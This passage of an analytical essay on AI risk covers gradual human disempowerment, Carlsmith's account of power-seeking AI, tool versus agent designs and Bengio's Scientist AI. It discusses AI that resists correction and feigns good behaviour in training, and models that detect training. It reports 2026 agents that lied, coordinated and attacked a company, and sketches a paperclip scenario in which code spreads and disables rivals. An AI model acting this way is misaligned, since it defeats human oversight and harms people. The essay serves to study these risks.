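6. If this continues, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

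Much of the argument depends on the second claim. In the United States, pay for work accounts for about 60% of national income, and consumer spending for about 70%. People can buy what they want largely because someone needs their labour. Similarly, states have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave even harsh governments some reason to educate people and keep their support. A state funded by taxes on AI companies that used machines to enforce its laws would have less reason to do either.

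Culture has had a comparable safeguard, because an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could survive without human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment from "absolute" disempowerment, which is worse. In the relative case, people might live comfortably on investments or state payments while making fewer and fewer important decisions. In the absolute case, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them. Redistribution could prevent poverty in the relative case, but the institutions supporting people would no longer need them.

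The argument requires AI that can replace people in nearly every role, but not a single general AI or a coordinated attempt to seize power. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. If AI left a large set of valuable jobs to humans, people would keep much of their bargaining power. AI systems would therefore have to cover a very broad range of work between them, though a collection of specialised systems might be enough.

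People can supply all the goals that lead to a gradual loss of control to AI. A business wants lower costs, a politician wants votes, and a lonely person wants company. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity losing control gradually as local decisions to delegate accumulate, many of them sensible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, suggests how small cases might add up. If teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone, but their work reflected human values less faithfully, then more of the economy and culture would drift from those values too.

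An AI with a goal of its own could also produce this outcome. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI aiming at human welfare might have reason to leave people with formal authority but no effective power, even if it had no competitors and its goal was not wrongly chosen. So if people ended up in this position, we could not tell from that alone whether competition or one system's planning had caused it.

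### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main actor in history and people as bystanders. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but not feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or their vote may organise, strike or elect governments that restrict AI, and countries may take very different paths. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives.

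This is a good objection to any prediction of a smooth decline. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that people would struggle to use one institution to repair another, because the same pressures affect them all. A government that restricted AI might lose investment to its neighbours, and the companies that gained the investment could spend some of it on lobbying.

The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works when employers need the strikers, and a tax revolt works when the state needs taxpayers' money. People could change the rules if they resisted while both were still true, but they would have much less leverage once machines did most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth and apparent prosperity might hide the change in the meantime. Jedlička may be right that people will react early, but their reaction would also have to succeed,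 perhaps in several competing countries at once.

### Seizure of power: Carlsmith's three conditions

An AI that seizes power has to do more than serve as a tool or add to a harmful trend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, limits his argument to systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give whoever does them well significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
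- **Agentic planning:** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** The model it plans with is accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Each condition excludes some systems that meet another. AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only the Go board, so it can't consider what would happen if someone switched it off. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense unless it chooses its words to promote some objective. A robot that understood its situation and made plans, but was worse than people at everything that mattered, would be easy to stop.

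Carlsmith argues that power is useful for almost any objective. A system trying to make a medicine, win an election or avoid being changed is more likely to succeed with more money, more computers and fewer people able to interfere. If such systems had objectives that conflicted with what people wanted, they might seek power by default, and some might gain enough to disempower humanity permanently. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, an estimate he described as subjective and highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

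This route depends on goals more than the others do, because the goal explains why the system would resist. Carlsmith contrasts it with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to evade the cleanup. A power-seeking AI would anticipate people's next move and try to prevent it. If an AI has no interest in keeping its power, he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened everyone.

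The goal doesn't have to be permanent at the outset. Carlsmith counts systems that start planning only after someone gives them a task, and he doesn't assume that their objectives stay the same in every situation. But a system that dropped its goal whenever the right person told it to would not hold on to power against that person. To do that, it would have to either keep its goal despite being told to stop or take orders from someone else, as when a dictator uses an obedient AI to seize a country. In the second case, the person giving the orders supplies both the goal and the determination to keep it, and the seizure is a kind of misuse.

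In Christiano's second scenario, persistent goals might spread without anyone wanting them. If training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that perform well, a system that wanted influence would have a reason to perform well, because good performance would earn it more trust and work. Testing for good behaviour might then favour systems skilled at appearing well behaved. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. He also noted that training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do what people wanted before it became sophisticated enough to pretend.

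Carlsmith deliberately avoids requiring AGI, and he allows the capable system to consist of many smaller ones. Superhuman hacking and persuasion might be enough even if the system were poor at surgery. Transformer's article therefore seems to go slightly too far in claiming that loss of control requires AGI. But it is difficult for a truly narrow system to have strategic awareness. To foresee how a government would respond to a theft of computing power, a system must know a lot about people, law, money and machines.

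### The four routes compared

| Route | Must the AI be general? | Must it have goals? | Who or what supplies the goal otherwise? | What makes the harm hard to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | No, but a general model helps people with less skill | No, but an agent saves the attacker's time | The attacker | The attacker hides and adapts; some harms spread by themselves |
| Accident | No | No, but an agent may work round safeguards | People set limited tasks, and nobody aims at the damage | Speed, and connections between systems |
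| Gradual loss of influence | No single system must be, but together they must replace most human work | Supplied goals are enough | Companies, governments, users and the competition between them | People come to depend on the systems and lose their leverage |
| Seizure of power by an AI | Broad enough to understand people and power | Yes, and it must keep them when people try to correct it | A person could supply the first goal | The AI works against correction |

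### Is AGI the wrong category?

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), a paper in *AI and Ethics*, argues that AGI is a poor description of the systems that pose the greatest risks, because how much an AI can do depends on the other agents around it, and definitions of AGI leave them out. It proposes measuring "power-intelligence" instead, an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. The paper calls an AI dangerous if it has a lot of this capacity and its relationships with others, such as competition or dependence, might give it an incentive to harm them.

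The proposal deals well with some cases that a test of general ability would miss. An AI that only managed electricity supplies would score badly on a broad test of mental skills, but a country might depend on it. A very capable general model that nobody had connected to anything would have much less influence. Under the paper's definition, though, the danger still comes from an agent with incentives. A protein-design program has no incentive to harm anyone, and the selling program of 2010 gained nothing from the crash, so neither fits the definition easily.

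A defender of AGI as the main category could reply that people can correct these other harms, however terrible, and that only a general, goal-directed system would resist correction. The flash crash supports this reply, since a five-second pause was enough to steady the E-mini market. So does Carlsmith's contrast between a power-seeking AI and nuclear contamination.

The reply is right about one kind of resistance, where the AI itself anticipates what people will do and adapts. But correction can fail for other reasons. An attacker using a tool without goals can resist attempts to stop it. Nobody can recall a design program from everyone who has downloaded it, and a pathogen spreads without any intelligence. Carlsmith acknowledges that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to his worry than contamination is, though they lack the agency he has in mind. In the gradual scenarios, companies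 and voters who benefit from AI may defend it more effectively than it could defend itself.

Generality and goals therefore matter most for judging which systems might work against their developers, but they are a poor test of which systems need any control. A law that applied only to AGI would leave out most of the 1,107 biological tools, including the eight that combined high potential for misuse with fully open code.

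## Can powerful AI be built without goals, and would it stay that way?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should expect a very capable AI to be a tool rather than an agent. A tool AI answers questions or gives advice and leaves action to people. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the user the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick them into accepting the first.

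*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a critical essay by the writer Gwern, quotes Karnofsky's explanation of the difference between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then takes that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, and he expected AGI to work the same way. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services relies on a similar separation.

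People still have to understand the advice, and a tool's summary might leave out the drawback they would care about most, a point Gwern credits to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Karnofsky's proposal also left a larger gap, because nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand the way programmers decide how a route planner scores routes. The network's developers need some other reason to believe that training hasn't given it goals.

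### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to supply such a reason comes from Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and a question-answering component uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. They expect no goals to form, for several reasons:

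- Training depends only on a fixed set of data, so the system gains nothing by changing the world.
- The training objective has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it.
- The system keeps no memory between questions that it could use to carry out a plan.
- It gives more weight to simple theories, and a theory with a hidden agenda is more complicated than an honest one.
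- Users can ask what would happen in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

The training data is a problem because people wrote most of it, and people have goals. A model that learns to continue human text may learn to imitate a wish to survive, for example. Scientist AI would instead treat nearly every text as a claim that somebody made. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of people who say the Earth is flat. Scientist AI would look for the best explanation of why they say so, which might be that they belong to a group with false beliefs.

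Suppose that a company claims its new drug works. Before the claim, the system puts the chance that the drug works at 30%. It thinks the company would make the claim 95% of the time if the drug worked and 80% of the time if it didn't. The updated probability is

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

so the claim makes little difference. A model that imitated the company would say that the drug worked.

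Forecasts can also change what they forecast. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is p, a forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). For an evenly matched election, that is 0.25. If voters trusted the forecaster so much that its forecast could raise one candidate's chances to 90%, its expected penalty would fall to 0.09. Training that rewarded accuracy after publication could therefore teach a forecaster to influence elections.

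To prevent this, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires training to be "consequence-invariant". Developers may judge the predictor by how well it explains data they already have, but never by what happens after they release its answers. Even choosing between two versions by how accurate their answers proved after release would break this rule. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers without preferring any of them.

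### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They assume that a "guardrail" checks each answer before release. The guardrail asks the predictor how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large. A predictor is dangerous if, even with this check, using it would raise the odds of the harm beyond an agreed limit. Their theorem puts a limit on the chance of getting one:

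P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Suppose we group the predictors that could exist before training by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C caps the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but showing that R and C are small is difficult, and nobody has measured either.

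The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with the guardrail making 100 wrong judgements about each of them. If 1% of predictors made any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

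They add that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes could easily have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treated emotional dependence as harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If one predictor in 10,000 had this flaw, R could be far too large to be reassuring.

C may be an even greater problem. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that goal-directed predictors make up an exponentially small share of all predictors, but RobertM's point about grammatical English suggests that training can reliably find extremely rare things. The reply is that training rewards grammatical English, whereas consequence-invariant training would not reward harm. But it might reward goal-directedness indirectly. Planning emerged in the Sokoban agent because it helped to solve puzzles, and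 some kind of internal planning might also help a predictor to explain data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such accidental links could raise C, and argue without proof that the effect would be small.

The guardrail also has a weakness, because many individually acceptable answers could do serious harm together. If each answer multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.01, then 1,000 answers would multiply them by about 21,000, raising a one-in-a-million chance to about one in 50. The 2026 paper treats safety over a series of answers as an extra condition that developers must check or assume.

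Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it internally represents as true. Scientist AI would have to state in ordinary language the hypotheses it relies on, and training would penalise explanations that don't support their conclusions. This may help a great deal, but the network could still contain beliefs that it can't put into words.

### What LawZero has built and measured

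Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the design, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero's published work is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that separates claims from facts must do, but it doesn't provide a finished program and leaves tests of the main assumptions to future work.

LawZero reports one experiment on existing language models. Researchers disturbed a model's activations while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these types of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about current models, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI would work.

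Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from scratch and to retrain existing models on the relabelled data. Retraining is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to models trained this way from the start. LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments, but a full-sized system would need funding closer to that of a leading AI company. Wiblin, the interviewer, notes critics' concern that the work may arrive too late to matter.

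### Would people choose tools over agents?

Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents even if they are safer, partly because agents are more useful. People don't want good advice about which route to take so much as they want to arrive without having to drive. A person who must approve every action also limits the whole system's speed. If human approval takes up a share h of the original time, and the AI does the rest s times faster, the overall speed-up is

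1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

When h is one half, even an AI that does its part 100 times faster makes the whole process only 1.98 times faster. Gwern adds that the human contribution may eventually become harmful. In "advanced chess", where people played with the help of chess programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, Gwern says, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

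Products released in 2026 support this argument. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts that the user connects, sometimes without waiting for a request. Meta offers a competing agent called Muse. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. People who set up an account may not trust an agent with important decisions, but companies clearly expect people to pay for action as well as advice.

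Customers may not want AI with strong or persistent goals. Katja Grace, who also defended a limited version of the argument from consistent preferences, thinks markets may favour systems that are only weakly goal-directed. For instance, a business that uses an AI bookkeeper wants the accounts finished, but doesn't want the AI to threaten a supplier who is late with an invoice. Someone who tells a shopping agent to cancel an order will be annoyed if the agent buys the item anyway. Dots and Muse are compatible with Grace's view, because an agent can be very useful while pursuing only the goals it's given and dropping them when asked.

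However, customers don't directly choose what training produces. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a customer wouldn't have wanted it either. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes agents in that summer's incidents as having coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Customers may favour agents that persist on long tasks and reject those whose persistence becomes dangerous, but the same training might produce both kinds of persistence, and customers might not see the danger until after they had bought the product. The problem is harder when an agent acts without waiting for requests, since users have fewer chances to correct it.

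### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools even at answering questions, because a system learns more when it can choose what to do. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. Similarly, a network can choose which examples to study, how long to think about a problem, or when to consult a database. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can.

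The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to decline, which the agents in the 2026 incidents failed to do. Gwern's list of useful actions is also very broad, and includes "attention", in which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. A model can do this while answering a single question, without steering towards anything in the outside world.

Choosing experiments seems to require more agency, but Bengio argues that a predictor can help with this too. It can estimate how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory is true:

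information gain = H(before) − average H(after)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If two theories are equally likely, H is 1. An experiment whose result would leave one theory 90% likely, whichever way it turned out, would reduce H to about 0.47, for a gain of 0.53 bits. An experiment on which both theories make the same prediction would gain nothing. A scientist could run the most informative experiment and add the result to the data for the next version of the predictor. This would be slower than letting an AI run its own laboratory, so it weakens the argument that intelligence requires agency more than it weakens the argument from speed.

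The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents, but doubts that most of their intelligence will come from agency. He thinks the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to make predictions on fixed data. He describes GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift" that took 99.9% of the computing power, with a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. If he is right, an agent could get most of its knowledge from a large predictor that has no goals.

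Training practice in 2026 fits this picture less well. Developers still begin with prediction, but the later stages now do much more than adapt a finished model. For example, Moonshot AI's extra reinforcement learning made Kimi K3 much better at hacking, even though that training included no security tasks. This doesn't refute Barak, since the new training may have drawn on knowledge gained from prediction, but it shows that a model can improve greatly after the predictive stage. The share of computing power used in each stage is also a poor measure of how much that stage contributes.

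Training a model only to predict fixed data doesn't guarantee that it will lack goals. Gwern notes that GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after learning only to predict text, and Bengio suspects that, by imitating people, models have picked up a tendency to protect other AIs. If most intelligence comes from prediction, a design like Scientist AI is more promising, but developers would still need to stop the predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose writing it learned from.

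### How a tool can lead to an agent

A good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program can list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carry out the one most likely to succeed, and repeat in the new situation. The predictor still has no goals, but the whole system pursues one. Christiano's reply to Soares has the same consequence, because if a model is good at finding ways to reach any stated outcome, anyone using it can choose the outcome.

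Bengio now intends to build agents this way himself. He told 80,000 Hours that the world was demanding agents, and that after the guardrail, LawZero would next build an agentic Scientist AI with similar guarantees. The danger is that a search for effective actions will also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 10,000, and an agent proposes 100,000 harmful plans, about ten will get through. Bengio would train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail's answer is uncertain. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the published safety case doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor.

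A tool might also suggest the change. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner has. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so for almost any goal the best plan might be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated project that has this effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

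A commenter answered that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. If people ask a system to do a limited task and then stop, an agent that never stops would be a bad solution. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't prevent it from suggesting a plan that creates an agent. He is right, but "want" in his title is misleading, because a tool can rank a plan highly without caring whether anyone adopts it. The argument also requires a tool with enough information about itself to count itself as a resource, which a protein-structure predictor lacks. It therefore applies mainly to general tools, and only when the scoring of plans ignores the risks of creating an agent.

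### A request for paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* gives a detailed example of how this could happen without any hidden motive. The system in the story is a very good text predictor. It has no memory between answers and no wish to improve itself, and it can do about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. Events then unfold as follows:

1. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online.
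2. The user asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short computer program.
3. The program would ask the model for a list of ideas, ask it to write code for each idea, and run all the code.
4. The user reads the program and decides not to run it.
5. In an alternative version, the user does run it. Some of the code might simply crash or order far too many paperclips.
6. But one copy of the model might notice that the copies are badly coordinated, and write a new version of the program that keeps track of time and passes information between them.
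7. The new version spreads to other computers, improves itself further, and shuts down its less organised rivals.

The model proposed the program because it was an effective answer to the question. The essay concludes that the danger lies in "optimality", the search for highly effective plans, and that agents are a means such plans are likely to use. If people forbid one kind of agent, a sufficiently good search may find another kind, or a technology that is just as dangerous in human hands.

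The early steps are quite believable, since language models already write programs that call other models. The later steps require many things to go right. Each copy has only a few seconds of thought and a limited view of the whole, yet the copies have to fix one another's errors and gain access to more computers before anyone stops them. The essay presents this as possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

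One critic objected that agency and optimisation can't be separated so sharply under any reasonable definitions. The story supports this objection. A single answer from the model has little effect on the number of paperclips. The effect becomes large only when a program repeatedly queries the model for ideas, tries them, and builds on the results, and that loop is an agent. So agency supplies much of the optimisation, and limiting how long a system can act, or what it can act on, should reduce the danger even if the model is just as clever.

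The user's decision in step 4 matters for the same reason. The essay admits that refusing would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to persuade the user to run the program. People can refuse to run what a tool produces, but many products now run a model's code automatically because checking it takes time, which is the pressure Gwern described. Bengio accepts that a safe predictor wouldn't solve this problem. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself, so he thinks countries would also need to agree on how people may use it.
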